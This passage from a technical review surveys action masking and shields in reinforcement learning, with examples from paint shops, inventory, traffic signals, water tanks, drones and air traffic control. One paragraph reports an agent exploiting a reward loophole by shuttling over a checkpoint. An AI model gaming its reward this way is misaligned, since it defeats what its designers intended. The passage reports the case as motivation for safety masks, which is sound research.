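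The table gives results for ten colours from the more detailed paint shop paper by Stappert and colleagues. Each figure is the average percentage of extra colour changes compared with the best solution that any method found. Each agent trained for ten million steps, then sampled solutions for up to five minutes and kept the best.

| Masks | 2×2 buffer | 4×4 | 6×6 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 25.6 | 57.2 | 107.8 |
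| Invalid | 6.7 | 33.1 | 56.6 | 108.8 |
| Invalid, greedy retrieval | 7.9 | 16.6 | 43.1 | 99.3 |
| Invalid, greedy retrieval, fast track | 5.7 | 9.0 | 42.6 | 79.3 |
| All four | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 13.8 |

A mask that blocked only invalid actions brought no gain here. An agent with 16 actions or fewer can probably learn which ones are invalid within ten million steps, unlike an agent choosing among thousands in a strategy game. But with 15 colours and the 8×8 buffer, the same mask cut the excess from 151.9 to 90.2 percent.

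Greedy storage, the unproven rule, made the biggest difference on the two larger buffers. On the 6×6 buffer, adding it reduced the excess from 42.6 to 0.3 percent, far more than the two proven rules had achieved together. A designer who accepted only proven rules would have given up most of the benefit. On the 2×2 buffer, however, the unmasked agent beat the fully masked one with 5, 10 and 15 colours. The gaps were small and each average covers only ten car sequences, so chance may explain them.

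Learning still contributed a lot. A simple program that followed the greedy rules with no learning had an excess of 62.1 percent on the 6×6 buffer and 80.5 percent on the 8×8. But a program that also used the buffer's fill level to decide when to switch between storing and retrieving came within 2.6 percent of the best solution on the 8×8 buffer and beat every learned policy there. It had the advantage that Stappert and colleagues tuned its thresholds separately for each sequence. Even so, experts who can write rules this good may not need an agent.

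The paint shop also shows that a reader can find errors in a hand-written mask by working through its formula, which is rarely possible with a neural network. The published formula for greedy storage goes wrong once the last car has entered the buffer. It uses 0 both for an empty place and for the absence of an arriving car, so two free places in a lane count as a colour match. If no car at the front of a lane matches the current colour, greedy storage then permits only storing, but the invalid-action mask forbids storing, so the agent has no permitted action. The program used in the experiments presumably handles this case separately.

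### When a strict rule helps and when it does harm

Stappert and colleagues found that agents learned nothing useful in their second problem without a fairly strict mask. In this problem, a company has to keep its electricity load below a limit of 1.24 all day. It can switch off its air conditioning for 15 minutes at a time, but only three times a day. The agent is told whether it succeeded only at the end of the day.

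After a million training steps, the unmasked agent failed on all 100 test days, even with perfect load forecasts. This is probably because an untrained agent choosing at random uses up its three chances in about an hour and a half, so it almost never experiences a successful day.

The mask permitted switching off only if the forecast load reached a threshold. Thresholds of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60 were no better than no mask. With perfect forecasts, a threshold of 0.80 raised the success rate to 56 percent, and thresholds of 1.00 and 1.20 raised it to 100 percent. When the forecasts had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.20, the success rates for these three thresholds were 23, 31 and 61 percent. Part of that drop comes from false prohibitions, in which the mask blocks a switch-off that the company needs. For instance, if the threshold is 1.20 and the true load is about to reach 1.30,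 the forecast falls below the threshold about 31 percent of the time.

The strictest mask worked best at almost every noise level, but it also left the agent little to decide. With a threshold of 1.20 against a limit of 1.24, the rule is close to being a solution by itself. Stappert and colleagues don't report how well the rule would have done without an agent, so it's unclear how much learning contributed.

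Their third problem, inventory management, is the evidence that a mask can make the final result worse. Demand averages five units per period, the agent orders in multiples of ten, and holding a unit in stock costs 1 per period. The masks build on a standard rule of thumb, the base-stock rule, which is to order enough to bring the stock on hand plus the stock on order up to a fixed target. The target was 18 units when a lost sale cost 1, and 25 when it cost 4. The "near" mask permitted orders within ten units of the amount given by the rule. The "at least" mask permitted only orders of that amount or more.

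| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Near | At least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
| 1 | Random | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| 4 | Random | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

The figures are average costs per period. When a lost sale cost 4, both masks reduced average costs by 2.5 to 5.1 percent. When a lost sale cost 1, both masks raised average costs, by about 4 percent with fixed delivery times and by 9 and 16 percent with random ones.

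The base-stock rule approaches the best possible policy as lost sales become very expensive. If losing a sale costs no more than holding a unit for one period, it can be cheaper to run out occasionally, and the masks stopped the agent from learning this. The "at least" mask also has a rounding problem. With 17 units in stock or on order and a target of 18, it forbids ordering nothing, so the agent has to order ten and overshoots the target by nine. The "near" mask would have allowed the agent to order either nothing or ten.

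A rule can therefore become harmful when a price changes, even if the code has no errors. Training the masked agent would not reveal the problem, because the agent never tries the smaller orders. Stappert and colleagues suggest adjusting masks as the agent learns, or combining them with rewards for following a rule of thumb. Such rewards leave the agent free to find something better.

Evidence from driving is more mixed. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) reports on agents trained to steer a simulated car. Agents restricted to three fixed steering positions learned poorly, probably because they couldn't turn sharply or finely enough. An agent whose mask permitted only positions close to the current one succeeded on every test run on straight roads, but on only 25 percent of runs with one turn. The restriction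 itself may not be the cause, since another agent, which chose how much to change the steering within nearly the same limits, succeeded on 70 percent of the one-turn runs.

### Traffic lights as a graph

Traffic signals suit hand-written masks because the safety rules already exist and leave many choices open. *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Sabatelli, 2022), an early test, simulated a junction in the German town of Lemgo. The agent chooses the next phase from eight, each a combination of red and green lights that avoids dangerous conflicts.

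They represented the rules as a graph, with a node for each phase and an arrow for each legal change. Each arrow has timing conditions. For example, a phase with a green light for pedestrians must last at least 10 seconds before the lights can change to the same phase without pedestrians. To go from green for east–west traffic to green for north–south traffic, the junction must first show red on all sides for several seconds. At each step, the program checks which changes are currently allowed and masks every phase the junction cannot legally enter.

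Müller and Sabatelli compared this mask with their earlier safety layer, a form of replacement. The layer let the agent request any phase, but if the request was illegal, it kept the current phase or, once that phase had reached its maximum duration, moved to the next one. A third version added comfort rules to the mask. One of these prevented the lights from turning red and then green again for the same direction, which was sometimes efficient for the agent but annoys drivers.

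They trained five agents of each kind and ran each one ten times. The table shows averages for the best three of each five.

| | Safety layer | Mask | Mask with comfort rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue length, metres | 55.0 | 51.3 | 53.5 |
| Longest vehicle wait, seconds | 62.2 | 53.3 | 58.4 |
| Travel time, seconds | 53.1 | 50.5 | 51.4 |
| Longest pedestrian wait, seconds | 14.1 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
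| Total reward | −749.1 | −707.1 | −749.6 |

The mask improved the results for vehicles but made pedestrians wait about a third longer. The reward weighted each second of pedestrian waiting a quarter as much as a second of vehicle waiting, so an agent that learned the reward better had an incentive to favour cars. A mask that enforces legal phase changes cannot correct this, because a long wait for pedestrians breaks none of its rules.

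Comparing only the best three agents understates the advantage of masking. Two of the five agents with the safety layer got stuck in poor strategies during training, and no masked agent did. Across all five, the average reward was about −963 with the safety layer, −721 with the mask and −757 with the comfort rules added to the mask. The comfort rules made training more consistent. They lowered the reward slightly, but that isn't necessarily a defect, since the reward didn't measure driver stress.

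More recent studies use masks to enforce more realistic signal rules. In *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the mask forces an agent to keep the current phase through its minimum green time and the yellow and red intervals that follow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) applied similar rules to a simulated junction with the eight-phase structure of real signal controllers. Its agent reduced average delays by 11 to 32 percent compared with an optimised conventional controller that responds to traffic.

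An agent trained on one traffic pattern did worse when the pattern changed substantially, although training on varied patterns largely solved this. The minimum green time applies in all traffic conditions, so the hand-written part of the system doesn't depend on the training data. Kwesiga and colleagues still consider the technology unready for use on real streets.

### Rules about what happened earlier

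Timing rules require memory. A mask whose only input is the light's current color cannot distinguish a light that has been green for two seconds from one that has been green for twenty. Designers can add a timer for each rule, as Müller and Sabatelli did for each phase. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) presents a general method in which designers write one condition for each action, using a logic whose statements refer only to the present and the past.

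The logic adds two operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". $\ominus\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ was true one step ago. $\varphi\,S\,\psi$, read "$\varphi$ since $\psi$", means that $\psi$ is true now or was true at an earlier step, and $\varphi$ has been true at every step after that.

One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank whose inlet valve wears out if it switches too often. After opening or closing, the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the condition for opening it is

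$$\varphi_{\text{open}} = (\text{level} \le 93) \wedge (\text{closed} \to \ominus\,\text{closed} \wedge \ominus\ominus\,\text{closed}).$$

The second part allows a closed valve to open only if it was also closed one and two steps ago. Suppose the valve closes at second 5. The mask forbids opening at second 5, because the valve was open one step earlier, and at second 6, because it was open two steps earlier. At second 7, all three checks succeed, and the mask permits opening if the water level allows it. A rule based only on the water level and the valve's current position could not express this, because both can be the same at seconds 5 and 7.

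The 93-litre threshold leaves a safety margin. The valve lets in up to two litres per second and has to stay open for three seconds, so the level could rise from 93 to 99 litres before the valve can close.

The mask doesn't need to store the whole history. At each step, it keeps a true-or-false value for every part of every formula, and it computes the new values from the old ones and the current facts. For "since", the update is

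$$(\varphi\,S\,\psi)_t = \psi_t \vee \bigl(\varphi_t \wedge (\varphi\,S\,\psi)_{t-1}\bigr).$$

The work per step is proportional to the length of the formula and doesn't depend on how long the system has been running. Varricchione and colleagues also prove that if the agent's state includes these stored values, standard reinforcement learning can find the best policy among those that obey the rules. Even that policy may be poor if a rule is badly chosen, as in the inventory example.

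One test of the method used a simulated boat that was supposed to sail clockwise around a track. A loophole in the reward let the boat collect points by moving back and forth over one checkpoint, and an ordinary agent exploited this and made no net progress. The agent learned to sail proper laps when a mask restricted its moves. The mask permitted moving west only if the last checkpoint was the southern or eastern one, and it had similar rules for the other directions.

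In a second test, a robot served snacks and drinks to party guests but couldn't remember whom it had already served. Without a mask, a robot given extra rewards for following the rules broke them a median of 164.5 times. The mask ruled out violations, and the masked robot learned to finish its deliveries sooner.

Writing a separate condition for each action can leave the controller with no permitted action. In the tank example, the controller may close the valve only if the tank holds at least four litres of water and the valve, if open, has been open for three steps. If the valve opens at 93 litres and the level is 95 a second later, the controller may neither open nor close it. It needs a third action, leaving the valve alone, with its own condition. The method assumes that at least one action is always permitted, so designers have to check this themselves.

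### The cost and bias of written rules

Such checks take time, which is one of the main objections to hand-written masks. Another is that a mask contains the mistakes and assumptions of the people who wrote it. Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, acknowledged both problems when they trained an agent to defend a ship's control systems against a simulated cyber-attack, so they kept the mask simple. They wrote five rules with a security expert, such as not isolating a machine that is already isolated and not restoring a critical machine that is working.

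Even this small mask raised the average score from −2.791 to −0.743 in the hardest setting, which had false alarms, missed alerts and commands that sometimes failed. Adding training on easier settings first raised it to 0.137. A defender that followed a complete set of expert instructions scored −1.895 in the hardest setting, but did slightly better than the masked agent in the two easier ones. The experts' knowledge therefore worked better as a partial restriction than as complete instructions only when the alerts were unreliable.

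One of the five rules forbids isolating a machine that has no alert, which assumes that infected machines produce alerts. In the hardest setting, an infected machine had a 25 percent chance at each step of producing no alert, so the mask could prevent the agent from isolating it. The gain in score suggests that the mask's benefits outweighed this drawback in the simulation, but an attacker who knew the rule might concentrate on avoiding alerts.

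Defenders of written masks can therefore reply that a mask doesn't have to be complete to be useful. This holds under three conditions. First, the rules must rarely block an action the agent needs. The base-stock rule blocked such actions too often when lost sales were cheap. Second, the rules must remove enough bad choices to change what the agent experiences in training. The weaker thresholds in the electricity problem did not, and neither did the invalid-action mask in most of the paint shop tests. Third, checking a rule at every step must take little computation. In the building designs that Reboul and colleagues consider, checking a single action may require a long simulation.

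If a mask is meant for safety, the actions it fails to cover must also be harmless enough for the agent to learn about by trial. A missing rule in the paint shop wastes some paint, but an aircraft mask that overlooks one way for two planes to converge gives no protection in that case.

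## The case for computing the mask from a model

Another way to close such gaps is to compute the forbidden actions from a model of the environment instead of listing them by hand. People write down only what must never happen, and an algorithm works out which actions could lead to it. The resulting filter, called a shield, either masks those actions or replaces them.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) introduced the water tank described above in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, an early paper on this approach, and computed the tank's mask. They stated only the requirements for the water level and the valve, and how fast water can flow in and out. From these, the algorithm derived the thresholds of 93 litres for opening the valve and 4 litres for closing it, which people had to work out themselves for the hand-written version.

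### Why one step ahead is not enough

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. Suppose the car moves along a row of cells. At each step it can lower its speed by one, keep it, or raise it by one, and it then moves forward as many cells as its new speed. It is travelling at speed 3 with five free cells ahead. The table shows what happens after each choice if the car brakes as hard as it can from then on.

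| First action | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake to 2 | 3 cells left | 2 cells left | Stopped, 2 cells left |
| Stay at 3 | 2 cells left | 0 cells left | Over the edge |
| Accelerate to 4 | 1 cell left | Over the edge | |

A mask that looks one step ahead permits all three actions, since each leaves the car on the road. Looking two steps ahead rules out accelerating but still permits staying at 3, even though only braking is safe.

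A mask with a longer fixed lookahead still fails, but at higher speeds. A car at speed $v$ needs $v(v-1)/2$ free cells to stop, which is 3 cells at speed 3 and 45 at speed 10. The mask needs the full set of states from which the car can still stop.

### From the requirement to the mask

To build a shield, designers start with the safety requirement, which they usually write in temporal logic. The past-looking logic described earlier has a forward-looking counterpart, with operators such as $G$ for "always" and $X$ for "at the next step". For example, $G(\text{level} > 0)$ means that the tank never runs dry. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a state machine that reads each observation and action and enters an error state as soon as the system breaks the rule. For the valve rule, the automaton also tracks how recently the valve moved.

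The next step is to build an abstract model of the environment, which can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. In the tank example, the designers don't know how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The shield doesn't need this information, and the agent can learn it from the reward. The model must include everything the real tank could do that matters for safety, because missing behaviour can make the shield unsafe. Extra behaviour in the model makes the shield more cautious.

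The program combines the automaton and the model into a game between the agent and the environment. The agent picks an action, and the environment responds with any outcome the model allows, including the worst one. For the tank, this game has 602 states.

The algorithm then works backwards from the unsafe states. Let $D_0$ be the set of unsafe states and $\delta(s,a,e)$ the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ and the environment responds with $e$. Each round adds the states in which every action has at least one bad response:

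$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{s : \text{for every } a \text{ there is an } e \text{ with } \delta(s,a,e) \in D_k\}.$$

The rounds stop when there is nothing left to add. The remaining states form the winning region $W$, where the agent can stay safe indefinitely whatever the environment does. The mask permits the actions that are certain to stay there:

$$m(s,a) = 1 \iff \delta(s,a,e) \in W \text{ for every } e.$$

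In the car example, the first round adds the state with no free cells and speed 2, because even braking to 1 takes the car over the edge. The second round adds the state with two free cells and speed 3, because braking leads to the state just added and the other actions take the car over the edge immediately. The mask therefore forbids staying at speed 3 with five free cells.

Könighofer, who also led the Snake study, wrote *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (*Communications of the ACM*, November 2025) with Bloem and other researchers who work on shields. The environment's responses matter in the article's example of a delivery drone, which can fly north or east through a grid while a southwest wind may push it off course. A cell just west of a building is dangerous because the wind can carry a drone flying north into the wall. The backward computation treats this gust as a threat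 however rarely it blows. The computation's running time grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the requirement and always leaves at least one action. The designers of the hand-written tank conditions had to check this themselves. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. The shield can still block safe actions, because the real environment may never behave as badly as the model allows. In one state of the tank, for example, it forbids closing the valve even though the water level might stay the same.

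### Shields before and after the agent

Alshiekh and colleagues distinguish preemptive shields, which restrict the available actions before the agent chooses, from post-posed shields, which replace unsafe actions after the agent chooses them. A preemptive shield is therefore an action mask.

A preemptive shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts a mask, while a post-posed shield works with any algorithm, even an agent that can't be retrained. However, the drone study described earlier suggests that performance may suffer with a post-posed shield. Like a safety mask, a post-posed shield has to stay on after training.

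The agent can reduce the disruption by submitting a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues tried this in a grid world with a moving opponent. The only agent to find the best route ranked three actions and received no penalty when the shield rejected one. Agents that submitted a single action, or that received penalties, settled on worse routes.

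In another test, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, so it took just two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, a shield prevented violations without changing how well the agent learned.

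### Allowing a small risk

Treating every possible gust as certain can leave no safe action at all. A probabilistic shield instead permits actions whose risk is below a threshold. The risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s', h-1),$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that $s'$ comes next, and $p_{\min}(s', h-1)$ is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the following $h-1$ steps if the agent acts as safely as possible. The mask permits $a$ if its risk is at most $\delta$.

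Suppose an agent is walking along a slippery row two cells from a pool of lava. With probability 0.1 it slides one row closer, where even the safest action has a 0.05 chance of ending in the lava. If the agent is in danger only when it slides, the risk of this move is $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$. The mask allows the move if the risk threshold is 0.01, but not if it is 0.001.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents a tool that computes these risks for MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and turns them into an ordinary action mask. If no action meets the threshold, the mask permits the least risky ones. In the lava world mentioned earlier, agents trained with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early in training. They still fell into the lava a few times, which a threshold above zero allows.

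The threshold limits the risk of each decision, not of a whole episode. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a four-step task in which the agent chooses between A, which is harmless, and B, which has a 0.1 chance of disaster. The total chance of disaster must stay at or below 0.1, so the agent may take B only once. But the shield permits B at every step, because taking B now and A from then on would keep the risk from that step within the limit. An agent that always takes B has a $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34 percent, chance of disaster.

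A shield could keep count of the risks already taken, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that such shields are hard to compute and tend to be too cautious. A shield could also forbid B altogether, but in other tasks a rule that strict can block every action even though a safe policy exists, so they accept the weaker guarantee. The difference is large over long episodes. If 100 decisions each carry an independent risk of 0.01, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent, and even with a risk of 0.001 it is almost 10 percent. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee. It proves that its shield admits all the policies that meet the overall probability threshold and no others.

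Allowing a little risk can also help the agent learn. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver a package in a grid where the wind had a 5 percent chance of displacing it. They assessed risk over the next 20 steps and used risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Agents with lower thresholds crashed less, but those with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the one allowed no risk, which flew around the buildings.

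### Masks for continuous actions

A mask can check discrete actions one by one, but a steering angle or a rotor's thrust can take infinitely many values. The permitted actions then form a region, and the agent's choice has to fall inside it. Krasowski and colleagues proposed a simple mask that rescales the full action range to fit the permitted one, which requires both to be boxes with the same centre. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) developed three masks for any convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

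The ray mask draws a line from the centre $c$ of the permitted region through the action $a$ that the network chose, and shrinks distances along that line:

$$a' = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{permitted}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)}\,(a - c).$$

The two $\lambda$ values are the distances from $c$, in the direction of $a$, to the edge of the permitted region and to the edge of the full action space.

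Suppose an aircraft can change its heading by any angle from −30 to +30 degrees, and the mask permits only −30 to −10. The centre of the permitted range is −20. To the right of that centre, the permitted range extends 10 degrees and the full range extends 50, so the mask divides an action's distance from the centre by five. To the left, both ranges end at −30, so the mask leaves actions unchanged.

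| Network's choice | After the ray mask | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| −25 | −25 | −25 |
| −15 | −19 | −15 |
| 0 | −16 | −10 |
| +10 | −14 | −10 |
| +30 | −10 | −10 |

Projection moves every forbidden choice to the edge of the permitted set, so different choices can become the same. The ray mask keeps them distinct, but it also moves some choices that were already permitted, such as −15. Because the ray mask is one-to-one, Stolz and colleagues could show that the usual policy gradient update needs no correction.

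With the generator mask, the network outputs coordinates inside the permitted region. In the heading example, the network outputs a number $\beta$ between −1 and 1, and the aircraft turns by $-20 + 10\beta$ degrees. In higher dimensions the region has to be a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre and a set of directions called generators, and the network outputs one number for each generator. A hexagon of permitted actions has three generators, so the network outputs three numbers even though the action has only two.

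The distributional mask most closely resembles the masked softmax. It sets the probability density to zero outside the permitted region and rescales the rest. The resulting distribution has no simple sampling formula, so the program takes a random walk inside the region to choose each action. The exact gradient is also too hard to compute, so Stolz and colleagues treat the rescaling factor as a constant, which may slow learning.

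The researchers tested the masks on four tasks. In Seeker, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle. Two tasks involve stabilising a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, one in two dimensions and the other in three. In the fourth, a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk, and the episode ends if its joints exceed a power limit. For the quadrotors, the researchers computed a region of states in which a controller can always keep the drone despite bounded disturbances, much like the winning region of a shield. At each step, they searched for a large zonotope of actions that keep the drone inside that region.

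The table gives the average score per episode over ten trained agents. Higher is better.

| | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions permitted | 70% | 28% | 25% | about 8% |
| No mask | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.2 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
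| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run |

All three masks beat the unmasked agent in every task where they were tested. On the quadrotors, random replacement did about as well as masking. Stolz and colleagues suggest that masks have the advantage when the permitted region isn't too small. The walking task doesn't fit this explanation, because it had the smallest region and both masks tested there still did far better than replacement.

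The unmasked walker failed mainly because more than 92 percent of its possible actions ended the episode. Without the power limit, an ordinary agent scored 2,178, slightly more than the agent with the ray mask, but only 0.05 percent of its actions would have stayed within the limit.

The masks also take time to compute. Training on Seeker took less than three minutes without a mask and between 42 and 97 minutes with one, mostly because the program had to find the permitted region at every step. On the walking task, where the region never changes, training took 21 minutes without a mask, 33 with the generator mask and 58 with the ray mask. Stolz and colleagues estimated that the distributional mask would take about 60 hours, so they left it out.

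None of the three masks can represent a permitted region that is split into separate pieces. The earlier heading example permitted turns of −30, −10 and +30 degrees but not 0 or +10. In a continuous version of that example, each mask would have to drop either the left turns or the right turn, which creates a false prohibition.

### Masking, replacement and projection compared

The good results for replacement on the quadrotors agree with the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, who reviewed 47 papers and ran their own comparison. They trained agents to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a two-dimensional quadrotor, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. The safety check used the same set of safe states for every method, so the methods differed only in how they used it.

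Masking, replacement and projection all prevented every safety violation, while agents without a filter still committed violations after their learning had levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacement with a random safe action earned the highest average reward and intervened least. Projection was the hardest to use because small numerical errors sometimes left its optimisation problem without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues advise against it unless a designer already has a suitable formulation.

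Masking worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor. Part of the reason may be that the mask for continuous actions was box-shaped. In Stolz and colleagues' version of the quadrotor task, each action sets the thrust of a separate rotor, and the program often found no permitted box. With more flexible shapes, masking caught up with replacement. For discrete actions, Krasowski and colleagues found masking easy to implement and effective, and the mask in the traffic light study did better than replacement.

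Penalties are harder to judge. In the survey's quadrotor task, replacement and projection both did best when the agent lost some reward each time the filter changed its action. Alshiekh and colleagues saw the opposite in the grid world with an opponent, so a designer would have to test training with and without the penalty.

The methods also differ in how many actions they have to check. Masking discrete actions requires checking every action at every step. Replacing unsafe actions with a fixed fallback requires checking only the action the agent chose, provided that the fallback is known to be safe. This difference could matter for a controller with 200 possible instructions per aircraft.

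### What the guarantee depends on

The main weakness of shields, which their supporters acknowledge, is their dependence on a model. Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model, and that it can't prevent harm the model leaves out. For example, a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but it can't ensure that the drone's camera recognises a power line. Könighofer and colleagues list how to obtain a reliable model as an open problem. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says that designers seldom know the true transition probabilities, and it computes shields that hold for a range of probabilities. A program can estimate that range from samples.

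The 2017 construction guarantees safety only where the model is correct. If the environment does something the model rules out, it treats the game as won. For example, if the tank springs a leak and loses water faster than the model allows, every action from then on leads to a "winning" state, so the shield permits all of them. A real system would need an alarm for this case. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Fulton and Platzer that adds one, a monitor that compares each observed transition with the model.

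The requirement can also be incomplete. A shield that only prevents collisions allows a drone to stay on the ground forever. Shields can enforce some progress indirectly, for example by keeping the drone out of states where its battery can no longer last to the destination, but the agent still has to make the trip. Designers sometimes weaken the requirement on purpose. If a self-driving car had to be safe against anything other drivers might do, it might have no safe action, so some systems guarantee only that the car will not cause a collision itself.

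People therefore have to supply a model as well as the safety requirement. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their method, though they argue that it is impossible to tell which actions are safe without a model. The MiniGrid tool generates its models automatically, but only because a program already defines those grid worlds completely. For anything else, the user has to write the model in a specialised language, along with code that matches each observation to a state of the model. This is still worth the effort for a tank with one valve, because the flow limits are easier to state correctly than the thresholds that follow from them.

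Computing the mask from a model gets harder as more agents interact. One drone on a grid of 100 cells has 100 possible positions. Two drones have 10,000 joint positions, and six have a trillion. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, but warn that real applications may need far more. The MiniGrid tool stores every state explicitly, which limits it to small problems. For continuous systems, Krasowski and colleagues describe one exact method that becomes impractical beyond four state dimensions.

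One response is to split a central shield into a separate filter for each agent. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) traces this approach through earlier work. In its own experiments, shields could improve safety without making agents worse at their tasks. But separate filters may have to be stricter than a joint one. If two drones hover on either side of an empty cell, a joint shield can let either one in as long as the other stays out. Without communication, separate filters have to keep at least one drone out of that cell, even when the other is flying away.

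## Air traffic control as a test of written rules

Air traffic controllers work from detailed written rules. A program can check some of these rules in a line of code, so they should suit a hand-written mask, but others depend on judgement that experts have struggled to write down. Recent systems for steering aircraft handle those rules in different ways.

### The control task

Air traffic authorities divide airspace into sectors. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed simulation of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. This airspace has 32 basic sectors, which the centre merges into between 5 and 15 larger ones, depending on traffic. One tactical controller usually manages each merged sector, often with support from a planning controller.

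Each aircraft has a planned route and a flight level, which is its altitude in hundreds of feet (flight level 300 is 30,000 feet). Controllers of neighbouring sectors agree in advance where and at what level each aircraft will cross the boundary. The controller has to keep aircraft apart, keep them inside the sector and hand them over as agreed.

In the London simulation, a controller or a program can send an aircraft directly to a waypoint, set its heading, speed or level, change how fast it climbs or descends, or tell the pilot to contact the next sector. Most of these instructions include a number, such as a heading, so one aircraft has well over 100 possible actions.

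Carvell and colleagues stress that good controllers give few instructions, because each one takes up radio time and adds to the workload of pilot and controller. A controller would say "turn left 30 degrees" once, whereas many trained agents would give three instructions to turn 10 degrees.

Aircraft also respond differently to the same instruction, because their weight, the wind and airline procedures vary. Pepper and colleagues tested their model's predicted descent rates for the Boeing 737-800, the most common aircraft in London's airspace, against a week of real flights. Its average error was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for an industry-standard model.

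### Which rules fit in a mask

The separation minimum is the easiest rule to write. UK trainees learn that aircraft closer than the 5-mile horizontal minimum must be at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. In the United States, the horizontal minimum is between 3 and 5 miles, depending on the type of facility and the quality of the radar data, according to the magazine Flying. Some rules have more conditions. For example, *Section 5. Radar Separation*, from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires a buffer at the edge of the radar display when one of the aircraft hasn't yet been identified on radar. The buffer is 6 miles wide within 40 miles of the antenna and 10 miles beyond that.

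A program can handle such conditions, but someone has to update it as the rules change. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's manual for controllers, *CAP 493 Manual of Air Traffic Services*, reached its 12th edition in October 2025, and supplements can make radical changes between editions.

Agreements between sectors are also easy to state, but a mask needs a prediction to enforce them. Suppose an aircraft flying at 400 knots (nautical miles per hour) has to lose 10,000 feet before it leaves the sector. At 2,000 feet per minute, the descent takes five minutes and about 33 nautical miles. A mask could therefore forbid level flight once the aircraft is within 33 miles of the boundary. But if the aircraft descends 566 feet per minute more slowly than predicted, it needs about 46 miles, and the mask will force the descent too late.

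A mask could limit the number of instructions by forbidding a second instruction to an aircraft within a minute of the first. This rule would be simple to write, but enforcing it would be dangerous because it would block even an urgent turn. A penalty suits this requirement better because the agent can still give the second instruction when necessary and accept the penalty.

Even applying the separation minimum takes judgement. Under the UK military regulation *RA3228 Issue 5*, controllers should increase the minimum when a pilot requests it or when the controller considers it necessary. A mask could enforce a larger fixed distance, such as 8 miles, but this would forbid many acceptable instructions on calm days and might still be too small in bad weather.

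Controllers also have to ensure separation, the stricter standard mentioned earlier, which requires aircraft to stay separated even if they receive no further instructions. Suppose one aircraft has to climb through the level of another that is crossing its path. The controller can first clear it to a level 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, then clear it higher once the two have passed. If the radio fails before the second clearance, the aircraft are still separated.

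A mask could test for this by projecting each aircraft's path forward, assuming it receives no further instructions. But the standard also covers variations in weather, pilots' response times and anything else that matters, so somebody has to decide how much variation the projection should include.

Experts' rules can miss part of this standard. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of an agent called Hawk on exercises for trainee controllers. Hawk's rules came from extensive interviews with experts. It kept all aircraft separated, but instructors found one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation, and its safety grade was unsatisfactory. Other criteria in the training scheme are even harder to turn into a mask, such as issuing clearances in good time and choosing the most appropriate way to separate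 two aircraft.

### Leaving separation out of the mask

One response is to put only the simplest rules in the mask. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, trained an agent that steers one aircraft and observes the three nearest others. At each step, the agent can turn the aircraft 5 degrees left or right, change its speed by 50 knots up or down, and move it one altitude level up or down. It can also leave any of the three unchanged, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combined actions.

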